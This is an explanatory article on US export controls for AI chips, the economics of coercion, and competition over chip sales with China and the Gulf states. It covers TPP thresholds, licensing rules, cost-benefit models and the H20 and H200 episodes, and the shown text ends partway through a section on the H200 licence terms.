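# AI Chip Export Controls in the Competition between the United States, China and the Gulf States

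## AI chips, export licences and the governments involved

Export controls on AI chips are US government rules on who abroad may buy the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Anyone sending these chips to a controlled destination or buyer must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. BIS issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022, mainly to target China. By the end of 2026, the licence requirement covered about 45 countries, including the Gulf states of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. These three states have the capital and energy for very large data centres, and the US and Chinese governments both court them.

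The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip export rules since 2022. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, then opened the way for sales of one older Nvidia chip to China and eased the terms for the UAE. In November 2026 it tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries.

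### What an advanced AI chip does

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Using the model means multiplying those numbers by other numbers and adding up the results, many billions of times. An AI chip is less flexible than an ordinary computer processor, but it can do many more of these calculations at once because it has thousands of small units that multiply and add in parallel.

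Training sets a model's parameters. Software feeds the model text in fragments called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, the usual benchmark chip, sustains perhaps 400 trillion operations per second on such work, so one H100 would need about 500 years and 2,000 would need three months. The largest developers train bigger models and buy chips by the tens of thousands.

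Running a trained model takes less arithmetic per token than training it, roughly two operations per parameter, but a popular service produces tokens for millions of people at once. Memory also becomes a bottleneck, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each step of an answer. Stored at one byte each, 70 billion parameters fill 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked right beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on HBM in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) explains that advanced models need the capacity and bandwidth HBM provides.

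### The few firms that make them

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs more of the world's AI chips than any other company. It keeps this lead partly because developers have written programs for its software tools for well over a decade, and moving those programs to another maker's chips takes time and money. AMD is its main American rival, and Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres.

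None of these designers runs a factory for such chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the chips, and the memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. To print the finest circuit patterns, the factories need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. TSMC or a packaging firm then joins the processor and memory into the finished product.

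A newcomer would have to match decades of know-how at whichever step it entered and spend tens of billions of dollars on a factory. That makes the trade unusually easy to police, since a government that can influence a handful of companies can influence most of the world's supply. But some of those companies are outside the United States, which makes control harder for Washington. An H100 can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Asia without entering the United States, so a rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss it.

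### How a US rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations. Its main instrument for controlling foreign-made goods is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory fits that description, since all of them use American design software or production tools.

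The rule covers only some of the products such a factory makes. BIS writes separate versions, each for a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers and uses. The October 2022 version covered advanced AI chips bound for China. By 2026 the version for AI chips applied to every destination, and the November rule keeps that scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

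US export controls restrict manufacture as well as sale. If a Chinese company designs a chip above the performance threshold and orders it from TSMC, the chip is a direct product of American tools, and TSMC needs a licence to ship it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) says it is extremely challenging to make chips above the thresholds without American technology, software or tools, and that the 2022 rule has significantly reduced China's ability to make them domestically.

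This kind of jurisdiction lasts only as long as foreign factories use American inputs, and each new restriction gives them a reason to "design out" those inputs. Companies pointed this out early, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) included the objection among the comments on its first rule. The bureau answered that it had narrowed the controls, considered how easily a buyer could replace a given item, and given firms in allied countries easier terms for the transition. These steps reduce the incentive to design out American inputs but do not remove it.

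### From shipment to licence

Jurisdiction only means that the regulations apply. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who is buying and what the buyer will do with it.

In 2024, a supplier in Taiwan would have needed a US licence to send H100 servers to a data centre in Riyadh, because the servers contained advanced AI chips and Saudi Arabia was in country group D:4. The US control list covers advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. US rules also sort destinations into groups, including D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Since October 2023, advanced AI chips have needed a licence for countries in any of these three groups, unless the country also belongs to a group of closer partners, A:5 or A:6.

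These groups are older than the chip controls, and their membership can look odd for that purpose. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran and North Korea in D:5, but also Haiti and Nicaragua. The Gulf states came under the chip controls through D:4, a group that BIS drew up over concerns about missiles. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5. That move alone would have ended the chip licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for all except approved buyers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

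The buyer could still have triggered the requirement if the data centre had been in a country outside all these groups. A company with its headquarters in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, needs a licence for these chips anywhere in the world. So does a buyer on the Entity List, BIS's list of companies, universities and other bodies that it considers a risk. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing advanced chips. It also applied a foreign direct product rule to them, to stop foreign factories from making the chips on their behalf. In January 2025 it added 16 more organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

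Chip factories have found the controls particularly hard to apply because a customer can misdescribe its design. BIS at first told them to treat a chip as suspect if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the licensing threshold, and that a customer could order a modest-looking chip and have a packaging firm build it into a more powerful product. The January 2025 rule therefore requires a factory that makes an advanced logic chip to assume it needs a licence, unless BIS has approved the designer or the packaging firm, or the designer meets set criteria.

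Commerce reviews each application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the review policy largely determines the chance of approval. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal unless it can show why its case is different, while a presumption of approval means it should expect a licence. Case-by-case review falls between the two and gives officials the most discretion. From 2022, applications for China faced a presumption of denial. In January 2026 Washington moved Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, to case-by-case review, according to a Reuters report carried in Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. The same policy applies to the licences for rented computing that BIS introduced in November 2026, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

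Approval usually comes with conditions, which the applicant may see in draft. The Commerce Department sent Nvidia proposed conditions for the H200 in early 2026, according to congressional testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is short:

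TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. An H100 performs at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, about 989 trillion per second, which gives the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

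Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has counted as advanced if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. Somewhat weaker chips also count if their performance per unit of area is high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it noticeably better at running large models.

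BIS also adds up TPP across whole data centres. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The technology site TechCrunch put the number at about 750, a figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 chips would train the 70-billion-parameter model in about eight months. The limit therefore allows serious work, but not training on the scale of the leading developers.

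### What the governments want

The US government's stated aim in restricting chip exports to China is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has argued since 2022 that advanced chips would help China design weapons, speed up military planning and extend surveillance, and that Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian firms and the armed forces. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release on the latest restrictions, also states that the US government wants the rest of the world to build on American technology. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) China's leaders want a chip industry that is "independent and controllable". That phrase is quoted here from a US rule that argues for restrictions, but it is consistent with China's conduct. Reuters reported that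 after the United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, the Chinese government limited the imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Chinese companies have more immediate needs, and Alibaba and ByteDance commented on the draft American conditions for the sale.

The Gulf states want computing capacity at home and a place in the AI industry that will outlast oil. *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, an article by Varghese in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, treats the July 2026 rule as a boost to the UAE's role as a global hub for AI. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have set up state-backed AI companies with similar ambitions. All three countries have some leverage with the US government because they can choose Chinese suppliers instead, though the quality of American chips also gives the US leverage over them.

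### Rule changes from October 2022 to December 2026

Sources often give two or three dates for a single rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) releases the text some days before the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, publishes it. For example, BIS dates its second round of controls to 17 October 2023, but the Federal Register published them on 25 October. The UAE rule took effect on 10 July 2026, according to BIS (2026), and was published on 14 July.

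Most of these measures are interim final rules, which bind companies immediately while BIS collects comments and may still revise the text. The comment period for the November 2026 rule runs until 19 January 2027. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it was applying the rule, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. On 1 December, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) described the rule's requirements as current law.

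| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chip-making tools bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2023 | BIS extends the same controls to Macau | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS adds chips of nearly comparable training capability and extends chip licensing to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
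| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and further chip-making tools | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement, and new duties for chip factories | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Mondaq |
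| December 2025 | The Trump administration gives the go-ahead for H200 sales to China | Khaleej Times |
| January 2026 | Washington moves H200 applications for China to case-by-case review | Izvestia.kiev.ua |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS moves the UAE into group A:5 and exempts approved buyers there from chip licences | Mondaq |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the licensed destinations, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

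## What a government weighs before it allows a chip export

A government deciding on a chip export compares two outcomes, one in which the buyer gets the chips and one in which it does not. Selling makes sense if

R + A + D > (L × H) + F

The left side is what the exporting country gains by selling rather than refusing, and the right side is what it loses. Most arguments about chip sales are claims about the size of one of these six terms, although the regulations contain no such formula and officials decide by debate among departments.

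### Gains from selling, losses from leakage

R is revenue, the profit and tax that the exporting country earns on the sale. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of loosening AI rules for the sake of competition, cites an estimate that export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter. Chip companies add that foreign sales pay for research at home. That is plausible, but the same paper cites a 2024 study by CSIS, a Washington research institute, that found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms.

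A is alignment, the political cooperation that a sale secures and a refusal would put at risk. A buyer might join American export controls, for example, or keep Chinese equipment out of its telephone networks. When the Biden administration issued its worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it had considered allies' wish to share in the technology, among other factors, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

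D is the value of denying the sale to a rival supplier. It depends on the chance that the rival could fill the order and on what the rival would gain in money, experience and programmers who learn its tools. If the rival has nothing to sell, D is zero. American industry puts great weight on this term. Jason Oxman, who heads a technology trade group, told FedScoop that the 2025 scheme threatened to "discourage the use of U.S. technology". Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported Nvidia's complaint that the scheme risked squandering America's technological advantage. While the rival is short of chips, however, every chip it exports is one that its own developers go without, and the government considering the sale may welcome that.

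L is the share of the compute that leaks to the rival through smuggling or rental, and nobody has a good estimate of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume, but do not provide, the ability to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect its passage through third countries and stop excluded users from renting equivalent computing power.

H is the harm that would follow if the rival could use the whole shipment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues for guarding AI chips as governments guard enriched uranium, cites analyses that find a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its benchmark scores. That is a reason to think compute matters, but the harm from a particular shipment also depends on how many chips the rival already has. Fifty thousand chips would matter much more to a country with 200,000 of them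 than to a country with two million.

F is what the home market forgoes when a chip is exported. It is zero if factories can supply everyone. If they can't, each export deprives a home developer of a chip they wanted, and F includes both the profit on the lost home sale and the value of the work the developer would have done with the chip.

### The same order with and without a competitor

Suppose a friendly but non-allied state applies to buy a large batch of chips. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

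| Term | Buyer has no other supplier | Buyer has a good rival supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (R) | 3 | 3 |
| Alignment (A) | 1 | 2 |
| Sales denied to the rival (D) | 0 | 3 |
| Total gain from selling | 4 | 8 |
| Leakage × harm (L × H) | 10% × 40 = 4 | 10% × 40 = 4 |
| Chips forgone at home (F) | 1 | 1 |
| Total loss from selling | 5 | 5 |
| Better choice | Refuse | Sell |

The chips, the leakage and the harm are the same in both columns, but the decision changes because refusal has different consequences. A buyer with no alternative goes without the chips and is slightly resentful, while a buyer with a good alternative signs with the rival, which gains a customer and perhaps political goodwill.

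Because leakage is the least certain number, it is useful to calculate the leakage share at which each sale breaks even. Rearranging the inequality gives this share as (R + A + D − F) ÷ H, which is 7.5% in the first case and 17.5% in the second. The government should sell in both cases if the true share is 5% and refuse in both if it is 20%. The competitor changes the decision only when the share is between 7.5% and 17.5%.

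The government can also attach conditions to a sale. Suppose inspections and limits on the data centre's customers would halve leakage to 5%. In the first case the loss falls to 3, below the gain of 4, so the sale becomes worthwhile. The buyer will probably accept the conditions because it has no other supplier. In the second case the government would like the same conditions, but if it insists and the buyer goes elsewhere, it loses a sale that was worth a net 3 even on loose terms. A government is therefore more likely to allow a sale, and to attach weaker conditions, when the buyer has a good alternative supplier.

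A shortage can reverse the second result. If home developers badly need chips and F rises from 1 to 5, the loss of 9 exceeds the gain of 8.

For direct sales to China, L is 100% because the buyer is in the rival country. With revenue of 3, denied sales of 3, no gain in alignment and F at 1, the sale is worthwhile only if H is below 5. Supporters of such sales have to argue that the particular chips would do China little good, or that China could soon make something similar.

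### Hubs and chokepoints

In the first case, the exporter has leverage because it controls something the buyer can't get elsewhere. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the best-known account of this kind of power. Farrell and Newman argue that newcomers to an economic network connect to the members that already have the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect information about whoever passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

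The state needs both authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can put it to use. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, with the internet. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and cut countries off from it. On the internet, American agencies collected vast amounts of information, but the government had no institution that could oblige American internet companies to exclude other states. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because there are so many sellers that no single point controls the trade.

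AI chips look much more like SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, than like oil, because a few companies make them and Washington has both legal reach over the factories and a licensing system to apply it. The November 2026 rule also extends Washington's ability to monitor who uses the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security now expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese-related persons own or control its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

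The legal basis for controlling rented computing is weaker. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and it had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of that authority.

Farrell and Newman also expected targets to respond. When Washington moved in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its whole reliance on foreign chips. That was four years before the first AI chip controls, so those controls alone can't explain China's drive for its own chips. Farrell and Newman worried more about America's allies, because they control some of the hubs or could credibly build their own. For chips, the equivalent would be a Dutch,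 Korean or Taiwanese decision to stop cooperating. The controls do burden some friendly countries. Holland & Knight note, for example, that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

### Why targets reduce their dependence

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this reaction into a mathematical model. One powerful country, the hegemon, controls an input that firms elsewhere want. Events happen in a fixed order:

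1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. It can favour the hegemon's input or a home-made alternative.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm pays, or changes its behaviour, or loses the input.
3. Firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

A firm accepts the hegemon's demands only if V − T ≥ V₀, where V is what the firm earns with the hegemon's input, T is the cost of the demands and V₀ is what the firm earns without the input. The hegemon can therefore extract at most V − V₀. For example, if a firm earns 10 with the input and 4 without it, it will give up as much as 6.

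The firm's own government knows that the hegemon will take everything above 4, so making the hegemon's input more useful to the firm is pointless. Raising the 4 does help, so in the simplest version of the model the government subsidises the home alternative and bans the hegemon's input altogether. Every country does the same, the hegemon loses its power, and all of them end up poorer than if nobody had been able to coerce. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and their general model produces only a tendency in that direction.

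The hegemon can do better by committing to limit what it takes. If it credibly promises to take only 20% of V, the firm pays 2 and keeps 8, which is more than the 4 it would have without the input, so its government has some reason to let it stay dependent. For chip exports, such a promise would mean stable rules under which buyers who meet known conditions keep their access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries gain access in return for assurances that others can verify. American policy has offered little stability, since the United States dropped a worldwide scheme after four months.

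The model has a further result that matters for any exporter close to a monopoly. Power rises steeply as the hegemon's share of an input approaches 100%. If the hegemon withholds its supplies, the price of the foreign inputs as a group rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − share))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can swap one country's product for another's. With σ set at 2 for easy arithmetic, a hegemon with 95% of supply can raise the price twentyfold, and one with 85% less than sevenfold. A rival that wins a tenth of the market has therefore done far more damage to the hegemon's leverage than to its sales. This gives the D term more weight than a market-share chart would suggest. Clayton and colleagues estimated their formula for finance and for broad groups of goods in 2019, however, and not for AI chips.

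### Where chips fit the models badly

The hegemon in this model threatens to cut firms off from an input to win concessions, and firms that comply keep the input. That describes American bargaining with the Gulf states fairly well but the controls on China poorly, since their main purpose is to keep the chips away, whatever China might offer. Denial delays China now but gives up future leverage, because a country already without the best chips has nothing more to lose by refusing American demands over them and has a strong reason to improve its alternative.

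The model also has a single country that can coerce, whereas China can threaten supplies of its own. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade crisis that hurts both sides. Each government comes under political pressure from shortages, and the two settle so that both gain equally from ending the crisis. The result is

concession = ½ × (pressure on the target − pressure on the coercer)

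If the pressure is 10 on the target and 6 on the coercer, the target gives up 2, and if the numbers are reversed, the coercer gives up 2. Public feeling also matters because a population that disapproves of giving in will put up with a larger shortage before it blames its own leaders. An American government that looked only at what China loses from a chip ban would misjudge the outcome.

Cutting off a buyer's chip supply has a less immediate effect than cutting a bank off from SWIFT, because a data centre that loses its American supplier can keep using the chips it already has for years. Once chips are delivered, the exporter's leverage lies mostly in the buyer's wish for more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile, which keeps that wish strong. The November rule is meant to extend the exporter's leverage to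 chips already delivered. If a foreign data centre starts providing too much compute to Chinese companies, chips already installed there can come under a new licence requirement, according to National Law Review.

These models and the inequality all treat a government as one actor with one set of preferences. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticizes an older sanctions model by the political scientist Daniel Drezner on these grounds, since it leaves out companies, civil society and factions within government. The criticism also applies to the exporter. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November 2026 rule, although BIS itself issues such rules. WilmerHale read this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. A department responsible for exports and one responsible for security may agree on every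 number except H, and the decision then depends on which of them the president listens to.

### How a race changes the sum

Rivalry with China makes American officials care more about the next few years and less about the decade after, which can change their decision even when the facts stay the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that denying chips to a rival is worth 2 a year for three years. The rival then has its own factories, and the exporter loses 1 a year in sales and influence for the next nine. Over the full twelve years, the exporter gains 6 and loses 9, a net loss of 3. A government that expects the race to be over in four years counts only the first year of losses, so it calculates a net gain of 5.

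In Drezner's model, as *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* summarises it, adversaries have incentives to impose sanctions whether or not the sanctions are likely to work. If so, a government's decision to deny chips to a rival is poor evidence that it expects the denial to succeed.

But urgency can also favour selling, at least to third countries. If the rival will have good chips to export in two years, the exporter has reason to sign up customers now, because they will find it expensive to leave once they have built on its tools. Farrell and Newman describe the same lock-in for networks in general. In the first worked case, where the buyer had no other supplier, refusing came out ahead of selling by 5 to 4. If refusing today might also mean losing that customer later, a loss of 3, then a chance of more than one in three is enough to favour selling.

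The theory of coercion supports this version too. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon may want to sell its exports cheaply, because cheap imports discourage other countries from building alternatives and leave them more dependent later. They are writing about Chinese manufacturing, but Nvidia could make the same argument for American chips.

The choice of policy depends a good deal on what the race is for. If the winner is whoever first builds some decisive AI system, the rival's compute over the next few years matters most, and H dominates. If the winner is whoever supplies the technology that the rest of the world uses, D and A dominate. A government can hold both views and act on them separately, refusing exports to China while seeking customers everywhere else. That works until a third country's data centres start serving Chinese customers, when the two policies conflict over the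 same data centres.

### Buyers who keep two suppliers bidding

Small trading countries should avoid depending too heavily on any one great power. The economist Albert Hirschman called this an elementary defensive principle in 1945, and it is the basic idea behind hedging. A small state usually can't build its own AI chips, so it hedges against dependence on one great power by buying chips from the other.

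*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models an American threat to restrict exports to a small European country unless it drops equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The United States can threaten individual firms or the government. Huawei's equipment becomes less useful as more firms abandon it, but each firm ignores its effect on the others when it decides whether to give in, so firms are easier to pressure one by one. A government takes that effect into account and bargains harder. But because it is responsible for the whole economy, the United States can use its hold over one sector to win concessions in another. The government case fits the Gulf better, because state-backed companies lead the AI effort there.

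A second supplier is valuable even to a buyer that never uses it. Suppose, using invented figures, that American technology is worth 10 to the buyer's economy and Chinese technology is worth 4. The United States can demand that the buyer give up the Chinese technology and make other concessions worth up to 6. If the Chinese offer improves to 8, the buyer still gives it up, but the other concessions shrink to 2. If the offer improves to 12, the United States can no longer get the buyer to give up all of it. The buyer keeps Chinese technology worth 2 and makes no other concessions.

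So a Gulf government has good reason to keep Chinese companies bidding and to let Washington know. It also has reason to exaggerate their offers. Nvidia has the same interest, since a strong Chinese competitor is its best argument for a licence. Officials who want to estimate D get much of their information from parties who gain when the estimate is high. An independent test of what Chinese suppliers can deliver, and in what numbers, would help them a lot.

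Buyers can cite a real case to explain why they hedge. In 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive two of the American developer Anthropic's AI models, Mythos and Fable. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised model, and international access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July. The episode was short, but it affected friendly countries as well as rivals, and a government planning a data centre for the next ten years has good reason to consider it.

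A buyer that hedges by running two kinds of chip has to maintain two sets of software, and neither reaches the scale it would have alone. To stay credible, the buyer may also have to place real orders with the second supplier from time to time. Washington may then conclude that the buyer is less aligned than it hoped, which lowers A, or that Chinese engineers will be working close to American chips, which raises L. A buyer that hedges too openly can be refused the licence it was trying to get on better terms.

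## Chip sales to China: denial and the sale of older models

Every chip sold to China goes to a rival of the United States, so the decision to sell depends on how much the chip adds to what Chinese developers already have and how much business the sale takes from Chinese chipmakers. American officials have changed their policy several times. From October 2022 they blocked sales of the most powerful chips but let Nvidia sell weaker ones that it designed to fit the rules. They stopped sales of the last of these, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 they made it possible to sell the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, but the Chinese government has kept most H200s out of the country.

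### The case for refusing

A developer has to divide its chips among training new models, running experiments and serving customers. At the speeds assumed earlier, training a model with 70 billion parameters would fully occupy 10,000 H200s for about 18 days. With 100,000 chips, the same company could train the model on a tenth of them and use the rest to serve customers. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argues that this kind of scale is a growing advantage in frontier AI. He adds that Huawei's latest chip still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. If so, even an old Nvidia chip gives a Chinese developer better performance than it can buy at home.

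The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies could then build some of the world's largest data centres, and Chinese laboratories could close in on the leading American models. Companies sought permission to sell China a similar number of AI chips, 3.4 million, but BIS approved a little over 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

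Denial would slow some kinds of AI progress more than others. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) points out that China also gathers data by using AI across its factories. Because freely available models reduce the computing needed for this, the resulting advantage depends less and less on the best chips. Even fully effective controls on training compute could therefore leave China ahead in industrial AI.

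The military argument against sales is that chips sold to Chinese businesses can't be kept from the Chinese armed forces. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a military planning tool. An exporter can screen the buyer, but Chinese cloud companies rent computing to many customers, and American officials have little means of checking who those customers are. The approved sales included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risk. BIS applies its own definition of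 a military user and evidently doesn't treat a place on the Pentagon's list as decisive. Being on the list doesn't prove that the army would use a company's chips, but the approvals do show that two parts of the US government judged the same buyers differently.

Chips are also scarce in the United States. According to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), Nvidia had few H200s left to sell by the end of 2025 because it had moved production to its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The company told Chinese clients that it planned to add capacity. If the factories are full, making more H200s for China means making fewer of the newer chips that American developers are waiting for.

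### The case for selling older chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Financial Express reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, said H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes discussions in Washington about selling China a good older chip while holding back the newest ones, so that Chinese companies would have less reason to develop their own.

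The argument about software is more persuasive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, therefore expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. When they can't, they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. Every developer who does so finds bugs, writes missing tools and learns the system, which makes Chinese chips a little more attractive to the next developer.

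The argument about revenue is weaker, at least for now. An H200 takes a sale from Huawei only if Huawei would otherwise have had a chip to sell. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese demand far exceeds domestic supply. As long as that lasts, Huawei can probably sell every good chip it makes, and an imported H200 mostly adds to China's total compute.

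Licensed sales have two further advantages. The seller has to tell BIS who is buying, and legal supply may draw customers away from the black market. When Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), though it may have recovered once it became clear that the legal chips weren't coming.

### The H20: designed to fit the rules

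The October 2022 rule restricted chips based on a combination of how fast they do arithmetic and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia created the A800 and H800 by reducing the data exchange speed and leaving the arithmetic speed almost unchanged. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s within a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. In October 2023, BIS tightened the rule to stop companies from designing chips just below its thresholds, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

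Nvidia then made the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. That kept it under the new threshold, but it still has the very fast memory needed to run a large model. ChinaTalk therefore rates the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for serving customers, although it is far worse for training.

Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban of April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they paid almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 a chip. Together, these chips had only as much arithmetic power as about 220,000 H100s, so buyers paid about $80,000 for the equivalent of each H100. That makes the H20 a very expensive chip for training models, though it makes more sense for companies that mainly want to run them.

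In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, and sales to China stopped. In July the US government allowed sales to resume in return for a share of the revenue, but they didn't resume in any volume because the Chinese government now restricted imports. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, but the American ban was in force for most of that quarter and is enough to explain the lack of sales. Later quarters are better evidence of Beijing's attitude. By the time Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, Huawei had overtaken it as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That ranking uses the chips' specified speeds, and Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice.

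### The terms for the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, a licence is not guaranteed, but BIS reviews an application case by case instead of presuming denial if the chip's performance is low enough and the exporter can certify a series of facts.

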